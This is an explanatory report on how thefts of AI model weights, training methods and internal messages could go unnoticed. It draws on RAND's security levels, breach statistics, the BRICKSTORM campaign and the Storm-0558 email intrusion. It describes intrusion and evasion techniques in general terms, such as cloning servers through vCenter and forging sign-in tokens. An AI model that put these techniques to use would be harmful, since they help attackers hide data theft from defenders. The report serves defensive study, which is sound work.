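# Would Anyone Notice? Silent Theft of AI Data and Why Attacks on Valuable Targets Succeed

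## What can be stolen from an AI company, and where a theft could be noticed

Data theft from an artificial intelligence (AI) company means copying, without permission, the files or knowledge that the company uses to build and run its models. The best-known target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so companies that sell access to their best models keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send questions over the internet. A thief may also want the methods behind the model, the training data or the staff's internal messages. In a silent theft, the thief damages nothing, demands no ransom and publishes nothing, so the owner may never learn of it.

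Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the American research organisation RAND. Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies about how attackers might steal model weights and what would stop them (RAND, 2024).

### The data and its worth to a thief

The weights of a leading model fill a terabyte or more. Companies seldom publish the size of their closed models, but the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download in July 2026. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

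A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments) with the finished model. Those training costs now look small beside the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that sum covers more than training. The thief still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights. The thief also escapes the owner's control. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on protecting AI companies from top-priority state attacks, points out in *Security* (2025) that whoever holds the weights can strip out the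 safety training that a company adds before release.

How long stolen weights stay valuable depends on what the thief wants them for. They stop giving a competitor an advantage once an equally good model is free to download. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, on a general index of capability that the research group Epoch AI maintains. The lag is longer for some skills, such as hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. So the commercial advantage lasts well under a year from release, and somewhat longer if the thief gets the model before it goes on sale. Time matters less to someone who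 wants to misuse a dangerous ability, because a model that can help with an attack today can still help with it in three years.

Training methods and the code that implements them are far smaller than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's work on weights, defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some need tens of thousands of lines of code while others fit into a few sentences, and the report finds no strong link between an insight's value and its size. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares the theft of one kilobyte of important secrets with the theft of two terabytes of weights. The ratio is two billion to one, although Dean's text puts it at about a million. Dean also assumes that around 1,000 employees at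 a leading company have broad access to these secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

Stolen methods give a thief the ability to build models, which carries over from one generation to the next. They could also reduce the thief's research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs which produced OpenAI's released models took about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two rival Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments and other exploratory work, part of which a rival can skip if it already knows the results. Denain and Wu looked for this saving in the accounts of the two Chinese companies, which trail the leaders and should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fitted the prediction but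 Z.ai did not, so the size of the saving remains uncertain. A thief also needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method. The method stays valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon somebody else finds it or a better one.

Training data is bulky and generally less exclusive. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, and notes that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A thief could collect much of it without breaking in. The parts worth stealing are the data a company made itself or paid experts to write, and the method for cleaning and mixing all the data. That method, like others, can be useful for several generations of models.

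Internal messages are valuable to a thief because they contain pieces of all the other assets. Researchers discuss results in chat channels and shared documents, and Dean names messaging platforms such as Slack as a way to steal methods without an insider's help. A few months of text from one research team would fit on any memory stick. The messages may also reveal which experiments failed, who has access to the weights and how the company's systems fit together. The technical content becomes outdated as methods change, but the details about people and systems stay useful for another break-in until the company changes its access or systems. Thiergart adds that knowing a company's secrets could help an adversary sabotage its work.

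### What a copy leaves behind

Unlike a stolen car, a copied file stays where it was, with the same name and contents. The model it belongs to still works for customers, so the owner finds nothing missing. Ransomware, by contrast, locks the victim's files and displays a demand, so even a company with no security staff finds out within hours.

The evidence that someone copied a file comes from side effects. A computer may have recorded that an account read the file, or a network device may have recorded that a large transfer left the building. These records exist only if somebody configured a system to make them, and they help only if somebody checks them before the system deletes them. A researcher who memorises a method and repeats it to a new employer creates no unusual record.

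### Four points at which someone could notice

An outside attacker, unlike an employee, first has to break in, usually with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw. The standard defence is endpoint monitoring, software on computers and servers that records activity and flags suspicious behaviour, such as a text document that launches a command program. Intrusion detection systems search network traffic for known patterns of attack, and login records show sign-ins from unfamiliar devices or countries. These defences can miss a thief with a valid password, who looks like the password's owner. They can also miss a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has issued a fix, because it may match no known pattern. Edge devices, the routers and gateways at a network's border, usually cannot run endpoint monitoring. In 2024 Cybersecurity Dive, citing guidance from more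 than a dozen government agencies, reported that attacks through privately owned routers were growing and that normal endpoint protection could not detect them.

The first machine an intruder breaks into rarely holds the data, so the intruder next moves through the network, finding more passwords, gaining administrator rights and reaching the right server. Account and network logs can reveal this. Behaviour analytics software compares each account with its own past and raises an alert when, say, someone in finance starts opening research code. Some companies also plant honeypots, which are decoy machines or files that no employee has reason to touch. Skilled intruders respond by "living off the land", which means using the administrative tools already installed so that their commands look like routine maintenance. CISA (2024), the American government's cybersecurity agency, cited the growth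 of this technique when it and its partners published advice on keeping event logs. Log retention, the length of time an organisation keeps those records, also limits what an investigation can find. If a company keeps its logs for 90 days and discovers an intruder after 200, it has lost the record of the first 110 days, including the entry.

The third chance to notice a theft comes during exfiltration, when the stolen data is moved out of the network. Data-loss-prevention software inspects outgoing files for sensitive labels or contents, other tools raise an alert when a machine sends far more than usual, and a company can cap the rate at which its most sensitive servers send data. Defenders have the best odds of catching weight theft at this stage, since RAND expects the size of weights to make theft easier to monitor or prevent, and a tight enough cap can stretch the copying from hours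 to months. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some called them extremely useful and said they need not disrupt legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to that work. A cap does not protect a one-kilobyte secret, which is small enough to fit in a photograph of a screen.

After the data has left, the owner depends mostly on a warning from the police, a spy agency or a security firm that has found the files for sale or gained a view of the attacker's servers. A company can prepare by planting canary traps, which are false details in confidential documents that expose a leak if they appear elsewhere. It can also study rivals' products for signs of its own methods, but resemblance is poor proof. The rival may have found the same idea independently, or may have used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation copies much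 of the original model's ability without taking its weights. If a thief runs stolen weights in a private data centre, the owner receives no signal from them.

One alarm at any point is enough to expose a theft, which seems to favour the defender. Write *p*₁ to *p*₄ for the chances of noticing at entry, movement, exit and later use. If the four were independent, the chance of a silent theft would be

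(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄),

and with even odds at each point only one theft in sixteen would escape. They are not independent. An attacker with administrator rights may be able to switch off the logs that would have shown both the movement and the exit, and the skill that defeats one tool tends to defeat others. The real chance of silence is therefore likely to be higher than the formula gives, most of all against the best attackers.

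### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's scale sorts operations by the attackers' capability into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, defined as the protection needed to stop it. The figures are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Typical cases | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
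| OC1 | One person with some professional security knowledge, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, able groups making a minor effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
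| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. It describes SL1 to SL4 systems as able to "likely thwart" their attackers, or most of them, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, which would require, among many other measures, keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use.

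The scale introduces means of detection at different levels. SL1 includes commercial endpoint protection and a log of who opened sensitive files. SL2 extends logging to every sensitive interaction with the weights. SL3 adds continuous automated searches for anomalies, along with honeypots, and SL4 adds hardware that limits the rate of output. A company that meets only SL2 may therefore have a full record of a theft without anyone having examined it. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3.

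RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
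- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

A vector qualified if there was evidence of real use, if several experts testified that it was secretly in use, or if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with SL1 defences. They rated eight vectors as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for state-level attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 vectors for stealing training methods, including new ones such as getting staff to reveal secrets in conversation.

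All of this is structured expert opinion. No one has measured how often an SL3 system stops an OC3 attack. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none occurred. How weak depends on one number, the chance *d* that a theft, had it happened, would have become known. If *p* is the probability one gave to a theft beforehand, then after a period in which none comes to light the probability is

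*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If the probability that a theft has occurred starts at 50% and 95% of thefts are discovered, hearing of none lowers it to about 5%, which is strong reassurance. If 20% of thefts are discovered, it falls only to 44%.

For the public, *d* is the chance that somebody notices the theft multiplied by the chance that somebody then discloses it. RAND's evidence is mainly about disclosure, so the chance of noticing needs separate evidence. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, but someone had noticed these attacks. RAND also states that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery, but it cites a study of how long zero-days, or secret software flaws, last. That is different from dwell time, the time between an attacker's entry and discovery.

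The second claim is that attacks succeed when a target is valuable enough to motivate capable attackers. This assumes both that valuable targets attract more effort and that enough effort will succeed. RAND supports the latter, judging that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It also lists organisations that suffered serious breaches despite spending heavily on security, including American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. However, these examples cannot show how often attacks succeed, because failed attacks seldom make the news.

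The claim can also become true by definition, if every failed attack counts as proof that the attacker was not capable enough. RAND's classes avoid this by defining capability in terms of people, time and money before anyone knows the result. A valuable target that withstood repeated OC4 operations would then count against the claim. Such a case would be hard to confirm, because an unbreached target looks the same from outside as one breached silently.

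## What breach statistics show, and what they cannot count

Companies that investigate break-ins publish many of the available figures on how quickly victims notice an intruder. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, has published one of the longest series, which began in 2010. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated during 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of work worldwide. High-tech companies accounted for 17% of the investigations, more than any other industry, so the sample includes organisations that resemble AI developers.

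An organisation calls in investigators after someone inside or outside it has noticed signs of a breach, so the data exclude intrusions that nobody has noticed. The figures show how victims discovered breaches, but not how many they missed.

### How soon victims notice, and who tells them

Median dwell time in the 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Koreans taking remote IT jobs under false identities. Intruders went undetected for a week or less in 41.5% of all the intrusions, and for more than a year in 6%.

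Mandiant also records who noticed first:

| First to notice | All cases | Ransomware | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 41% | 53% |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 15% | 37% |
| The attacker, typically through a ransom note | 14% | 44% | 10% |

Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, and they choose when to do it. When attackers announced themselves, the median dwell time was seven days. Some short dwell times in the statistics therefore depend more on when the attackers chose to reveal themselves than on how well the defenders could detect them.

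Ransomware featured in only 13% of the investigations, so more than half of the attackers' announcements must have come from other cases. In some of these, thieves lock nothing but threaten to publish what they took. In September 2025, for example, criminals using the name CL0P emailed companies to say that they had stolen documents from Oracle E-Business Suite, which is widely used business software. Mandiant then traced successful break-ins back to August and attempts back to July. If the thieves had kept the documents and sent no emails, the victims would have had to notice the theft themselves or hear of it from an outsider.

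A silent thief sends no such email. Outsiders are also less likely to discover the theft. Extortion gangs post the files of victims who refuse to pay on public leak sites, but a company or government that wants a rival's training methods for its own use has no reason to post them. Discovery then depends on the victim's own monitoring and on outsiders who can see into the attacker's operations. If the attackers behind the 14% had stayed silent, some of their victims would still have noticed later, so the share of breaches that stayed secret would have been lower than 14%.

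Even in breaches that are discovered, attackers often steal data without announcing it. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its investigations. Attackers combined theft with extortion in 16% of all investigations, which leaves about 24% with theft but no recorded demand. In the remaining 60%, investigators saw no sign of data theft, but they could have missed it if the victim hadn't kept the records that would show it.

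### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

A recent spying campaign shows how those records disappear. The intruders used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that let them return to a machine and give it commands. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025 at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. It attributes the campaign to groups with suspected links to China. The intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average.

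The available evidence suggests that the attackers usually got in through edge devices or remote-access equipment, in at least one case with a zero-day. They installed BRICKSTORM on appliances that could not run endpoint monitoring, and probably captured the passwords of people who logged in through them. They used those passwords to get into vCenter, the software many organisations use to control their virtual machines, which are servers that exist as files and share physical hardware.

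The attackers controlled vCenter, so they could copy a server without logging in to it. In at least two cases they cloned important machines such as the domain controller, which holds an organisation's password database. They never switched the clone on, so its security software never ran. They could then read the database from the copied disk and delete the clone. In a log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, 28 minutes passed between the start of cloning and the clone's deletion.

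The theft looked like ordinary work. In multiple cases the intruders signed in to the victim's internal code store with an employee's credentials and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files. They also read the email of selected people, sometimes developers and system administrators, through an application that had permission to open any mailbox. They routed their connections through BRICKSTORM, so the requests reached internal systems from a machine inside the network.

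In several cases the attackers then removed the backdoor, and investigators learned of it only by examining old backups. At one victim, they installed a new copy after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive until a date months away. Yoder and colleagues never saw the group use the same control address against two victims, so a list of addresses from one break-in would not have helped the next company detect its own break-in.

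By the time someone noticed an intrusion, much of the evidence had been deleted. According to Mandiant, many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. After an intrusion of average length, such an organisation has no logs from the first 303 days. Even 360 days of logs would not cover the first month, when the intruders got in. Detailed activity records from endpoint monitoring usually last 7 to 30 days. In many of the cases, Yoder and colleagues could not establish how the intruders had got in.

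The same gaps make it hard to tell what the intruders took. Mandiant warns that victims who cannot measure a theft may have to assume the worst when they inform their customers. At some victims, investigators could still reconstruct the code downloads and the cloning. vCenter had recorded the cloning in its own logs, but Mandiant finds that organisations often leave such logs out of their central monitoring, so a record of the theft may exist for a while without anyone looking at it.

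The campaign resembles the theft of an AI company's training methods more than the theft of its model weights. A repository of training code fits in a ZIP file. Yoder and colleagues describe no terabyte-scale transfer, which would have been harder to disguise as an administrator's routine traffic.

The campaign also provides some direct evidence of uncounted cases. In September 2025, Mandiant released a tool for finding BRICKSTORM. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of Mandiant's consulting arm, told reporters that organisations using the tool would find compromises, some of them already over. This was a forecast from a company that sells investigations, and it included no number. Still, Yoder and colleagues knew of multiple customers who had found the backdoor by scanning their backups. An intrusion can therefore go unnoticed for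 a year and be found once somebody publishes what to look for, if the victim still has old backups to search.

### How missing cases distort the median

Suppose attackers break into 100 organisations. The victims discover 45 of the intrusions after 10 days and 25 after 120 days, and never discover the other 30. An investigation firm that handles every discovered case sees 70 of them. It reports a median dwell time of 10 days, because more than half of those 70 were discovered that quickly.

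When all 100 intrusions are ordered by duration, the 30 undiscovered ones come last because they outlast every discovered one. The midpoint, between the 50th and 51st cases, then falls among the slow discoveries. The true median is 120 days, twelve times the reported figure, although the firm made no mistake with any case it saw.

More data of the same kind would not correct the error. If there were 300 undiscovered intrusions instead of 30, the firm would still report 10 days, even though the typical victim would never discover the intrusion.

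The same reasoning shows roughly how sensitive Mandiant's own median is to undiscovered intrusions. Of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, 61.6% were discovered within 30 days and 88.3% within six months. If these cases are typical of all discovered intrusions, and more than about 19% of all intrusions go undiscovered, the true median is over a month instead of two weeks. If more than about 43% do, it is over six months. Nobody knows the real share, and it probably differs greatly between careless criminals and patient spies.

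Missing cases also make year-to-year changes hard to interpret. If the victims in the example improved their monitoring and found the 30 hidden intrusions after 400 days, the reported median would rise from 10 days to 120, even though security had improved. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers its investigators encountered in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. Spies may have become more active, or victims may have become better at finding them, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

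The share of victims who notice a breach themselves needs the same correction, because Mandiant's 52% is a share of discovered breaches. If 30% of breaches go undiscovered, victims themselves notice about 36% of all breaches.

### Signs that detection has improved

The statistics are still useful despite the missing cases, and some trends count against a pessimistic view. Victims discovered 43% of recorded breaches themselves in 2024 and 52% in 2025. They learned of 14% from the attackers in both years, so the whole increase came from a fall in the share reported by outsiders. Victims who discovered a breach themselves did so after a median of 9 days, compared with 25 days when an outsider told them.

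One year's rise could be noise or a change in Mandiant's clients. Victims discovered 62% of intrusions themselves in 2017 but only 37% in 2022, so the latest figure returns to a level defenders had reached before. The long-run fall in median dwell time is more impressive, from 416 days in 2011 to 99 in 2016 and 24 in 2020. Intrusions lasting more than a year fell from 14.2% of cases in 2020 to 6% in 2025.

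The growth of ransomware does not explain the current short dwell times, although gangs that announce themselves do bring the median down. Among the 2025 intrusions that did not involve ransomware, victims or others discovered 40.5% within a week, almost the same as the share for all cases. Victims made 53% of the first discoveries in that group. Intruders who do not announce themselves therefore do get caught, often quickly.

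This is good evidence about the average attacker but weaker evidence about the most capable ones. The espionage median of 122 days is more relevant to an AI company worried about a state-backed group, but it too covers only spies who were discovered. A leading AI company may have better monitoring than Mandiant's typical client, but it may also face attackers who put in more effort than usual. The averages are not enough to determine which difference matters more.

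### A larger dataset with the same gap

The American telecoms company Verizon compiles a much larger collection. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on almost a hundred contributors, including investigation firms, police forces and insurance brokers. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Having so many contributors reduces the influence of any one firm's clients on the figures.

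The two datasets agree closely on how often attackers get in through software flaws, which were the starting point in 31% of Verizon's breaches and 32% of the Mandiant investigations in which the entry was known. They differ widely on ransomware, which accounts for 48% of Verizon's breaches but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Part of the gap exists because Mandiant's total, unlike Verizon's, includes intrusions with no confirmed loss of data. Much of the rest probably depends on who reports to whom. A ransomware victim may have to deal with an insurer or the police, while the victim of a quiet theft has less reason to contact either.

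Spying motivated about 13% of the breaches Verizon studied, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Positive Technologies. The share varies by industry, from 2% in healthcare to 15% in manufacturing and 21% in education. Verizon cautions that differences between industries can come from reporting rules and outside scrutiny as well as from the threats themselves. A low share may therefore mean that few spies were interested in an industry, or that few of their victims noticed or reported the spying.

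Verizon's definitions also exclude many silent thefts. It counts an incident as a breach only if somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. A company that finds BRICKSTORM on a router after its logs have expired may be unable to confirm any loss. Its case would then count only as an incident, even if the intruders had copied every repository. A theft that nobody noticed would not be counted as either. Verizon's sample of 22,000 breaches lets it describe discovered cases more precisely than Mandiant can, but does not help it count undiscovered ones.

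### What silence is worth

A company can also apply the earlier formula for what the public can infer from silence, *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), to its own network. *p* is still the prior probability of a theft, but *d* is now the chance that the company itself would have learned of the theft by today. The formula does not account for false alarms.

Imagine 1,000 companies, each with a 20% chance of a theft, so about 200 suffer one and 800 do not. If *d*, the chance that a victim detects the theft, is 90%, then 180 victims detect it and 20 do not. Those 20 are about 2% of the 820 companies that detect nothing, so detecting nothing is strong evidence that no theft occurred. If *d* is 30%, only 60 victims detect the theft. The other 140 are about 15% of the 940 companies that detect nothing, which is only slightly below the original 20%.

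| Probability of theft beforehand | After silence, *d* = 90% | After silence, *d* = 60% | After silence, *d* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| 50% | 9% | 29% | 41% |

When detection is poor, the answer depends mostly on what a person believed at the start. After a year with no detected theft, someone who began at 5% can still be at 4%, and someone who began at 50% can still be at 41%. They would do better to argue about *d*, or about their reasons for their starting figures, than about the lack of detected theft.

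The value of *d* also depends on how much time has passed. Mandiant's median for espionage means that half of the cases eventually discovered were still hidden after 122 days. If victims eventually discover 60% of such intrusions, the chance that they have noticed one four months after the break-in is only about 30%, and silence provides as little evidence as in the last column of the table. Waiting longer helps, but it helps less if the company deletes its logs after 90 days, because a later search has less to find.

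Breach statistics are not enough to calculate *d*, the share of all thefts that are discovered, because they include only the discovered ones. An estimate has to come from cases in which someone knows independently that a theft took place, for example because they staged it.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Although a successful attack can prove a system insecure, no period of use without one can prove it secure, because the first successful attack may still come. Herley (2016), a Microsoft researcher, examines the consequences of this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

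No observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure without a particular defensive measure. A critic would need to show that a system without the measure is secure, but can only show that it has not failed yet. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but someone who claims such passwords are insecure can still reply that the attack is yet to come.

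As a result, security advice tends to accumulate, because a new kind of attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. If some measures are useless, nobody finds out. This objection applies to RAND's list of requirements for its highest security level if every item is taken to be necessary. If a company kept its weights secure for ten years without an isolated network, that would not show that isolation was unnecessary.

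Herley treats the claim that a set of security measures is sufficient as testable, because one successful attack refutes it. He explicitly assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. If they do not, he writes, all statements about outcomes become unfalsifiable. Silent theft violates this assumption. A company could claim that its defences have kept its model weights safe, and if a theft went unnoticed, nobody would know that the claim was false.

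Both sides of the argument over AI security can therefore become overconfident. A company that cites its clean record may be relying on one that would look the same after a silent theft. A critic who says that spies have surely taken the weights already is just as hard to prove wrong, since the critic can attribute any lack of evidence to the spies' skill. The claim that valuable targets always fall to a sufficiently motivated attacker has a similar weakness. Herley uses almost that phrase as his example of a condition so vague that nobody can show it has been met.

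Herley's argument is limited to refutation, and evidence can change a probability without refuting anything. If a company would detect 90% of thefts, a year with no detections lowers a 20% suspicion of theft to 2%, which would satisfy most people even though a theft remains possible. Herley considers probabilistic methods very useful when they assume realistic limits on what attackers know and can spend. He argues that people who use untestable security measures get no feedback on whether they work, not that the measures are useless.

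Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a security measure should make an observable difference. A prediction also needs a time limit, because nobody can refute the claim that a theft will happen eventually. Comparing companies with and without a measure is the obvious test, but it needs a large sample. For an attack that hits one user in a million each year, he estimates that researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years. Only a handful of companies hold the weights of leading models, which is too few for such a comparison.

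A company can still make a testable prediction about an attack it arranges itself. It could have ten experienced professionals with a budget of $1 million, the resources of RAND's OC3 class, copy a terabyte of dummy weights, and predict that its staff will notice within seven days. A single copy that went unnoticed for that long would refute the prediction. A critic could predict that such a team will get the files out unnoticed in at least eight of ten attempts, a prediction that three failures would refute.

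## How thefts of government email were discovered

Single cases can explain what exposes a patient spy, which averages across thousands of breaches cannot. Thefts of government email are among the best documented cases, partly because public bodies have to answer to legislators for them. They are relevant to AI companies because staff there discuss research in messages much as officials discuss policy.

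### A stolen key to Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, spies read the email of American officials who managed relations with China. Microsoft, whose cloud service held the mail, attributed the theft to a China-based group it calls Storm-0558. The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the American government set up to study major incidents. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts of people connected to them. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

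The Storm-0558 spies could get into mailboxes without passwords because they held a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When a user signs in to a cloud mail service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short piece of data that the mail server accepts as proof of who the user is. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature. Anyone who holds the key can therefore create a valid token in another person's name.

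That key still worked in 2023, although Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still valid. The key also belonged to the system for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and should not have opened government mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun listing the valid keys for consumers and organisations in one place without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart, so Exchange Online, its cloud email service, accepted the consumer key for both kinds of account. The Board judged the intrusion preventable and concluded that the key and this flaw together opened essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

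Storm-0558 used this access sparingly. Microsoft believes the group weighed the information it wanted against the chance of discovery. The group sometimes connected through machines near its targets, probably to blend in with their normal traffic. Because the mail servers accepted the forged tokens as genuine, the victims had no failed logins or infected computers to find.

### The State Department's alarm

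On 15 June 2023, the State Department's security staff noticed anomalies in access to its mail. The next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written and named Big Yellow Taxi. The rule analysed MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to Exchange Online mailboxes. Staff had used the log to learn which applications normally accessed the department's mailboxes and how they behaved, so that the rule could flag departures from that pattern. It could therefore detect an intruder without information about how the intruder had got in.

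Staff could easily have dismissed the alerts, because the activity might have been normal, the rule had raised false alarms before, and they rated the event only moderately serious. They investigated anyway and called Microsoft the same day, a Friday. By Monday they had established that someone had read email in six accounts, including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. They found six more over the following days, and a thirteenth through a copy of a server the attackers had rented.

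The department told the FBI that the intruders were in its mailboxes from 13 to 20 June, so the first warning may have come only two days after they arrived. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that they had access to some mailboxes elsewhere for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the earliest access to 15 May, but 30 days of logs would reach back only to about that date from mid-June, and the Board heard that the theft may have started earlier.

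The department could write its rule only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, a more expensive package for government agencies. Customers without a premium licence could not see the MailItemsAccessed log, and few if any of the other victims had such a licence. Few organisations that had the log studied it in detail, because it is so large. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, later imitated the theft with its own tokens and concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Any customer who had the log and knew what was normal in it therefore had a chance of catching them.

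Microsoft had never collected the records for customers without the licence, so nobody could recover them afterwards. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim. The company first dated the theft there to 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the fuller logging for Commerce, but this recorded only new activity. British victims lacked the same records, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

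Microsoft wrongly assumed at first that the attackers had used stolen passwords or infected devices. On its advice, the NCSC spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, which produced no leads. Microsoft did not realise until 26 June that someone outside the company was signing tokens with its 2016 key. After Microsoft revoked the key, any further use of it had to come from the attackers. They kept trying it, which helped Microsoft work out how far their access had reached.

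Unlike breach statistics, the case provides a list of victims that does not depend on each victim noticing. Microsoft compiled it by tracing the attackers' activity through its own records. One of the 22 organisations on the list had raised the alarm by 16 June, a month after the first known access. This gives an estimate of about 5% for *d*, the chance that a victim notices. If an organisation with that chance of noticing initially puts the probability of a theft at 50%, detecting nothing should lower it only to 49%.

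The figure is rough. It covers one technique and about a month, and some of the 22 may have lost mail only after the State Department raised the alarm. Microsoft began notifying other victims on 19 June, so nobody knows how many would later have noticed on their own. But most of them lacked the log that exposed the theft, and would still have lacked it with more time.

### What Microsoft could not establish

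The State Department discovered that the attackers were reading its email, but no one detected the theft of the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how it was stolen, including an insider who took it when it was created and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. Nine months after the State Department discovered the intrusion, Microsoft was still investigating these hypotheses.

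The leading hypothesis is that Storm-0558 stole the key during an earlier break-in. The group was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft believes the group had infected the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a networking company Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials and let the infected device connect to its network. The intruders then captured one of the engineer's login tokens and searched for documents about how Microsoft managed identity. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, but it knows of no other intrusion by the group.

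In September 2023, Microsoft announced how the group had probably obtained the key. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the resulting crash dump, a file recording what was in the system's memory, had contained the key. Staff had then moved the file to a less protected network that the engineer's account could reach. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It corrected the statement in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Board found that Microsoft had no logs showing how or when the key was stolen, and could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

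If the key was stolen in the 2021 intrusion, Microsoft lost one of its most valuable secrets about two years before anyone knew. A signing key is tiny, like an AI company's most compact training methods, so a limit on large transfers would not have stopped the theft. Microsoft learned of it because the thieves used the key against a customer who was watching closely. If they had targeted only customers without the premium log, they might have kept their access much longer.

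### A congressman and a bank regulator

Storm-0558 also got into the email of Don Bacon, a Republican member of the House Armed Services Committee and of a group of representatives concerned with Taiwan. The first sign he noticed was an email from Microsoft that prompted him to change his password. He thought it might be a fraud, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly. A new password could not block forged tokens, which work without one. About a month after that email, the FBI told him that spies had been in his personal account.

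Other victims had similar doubts. Microsoft sent its warnings by text message, email and pop-up notice, but some recipients told the FBI they had thought the warnings were spam. The FBI then arranged to notify every account owner it had identified. A victim may therefore not hear of a theft, or not believe it happened, even after an outsider has detected it.

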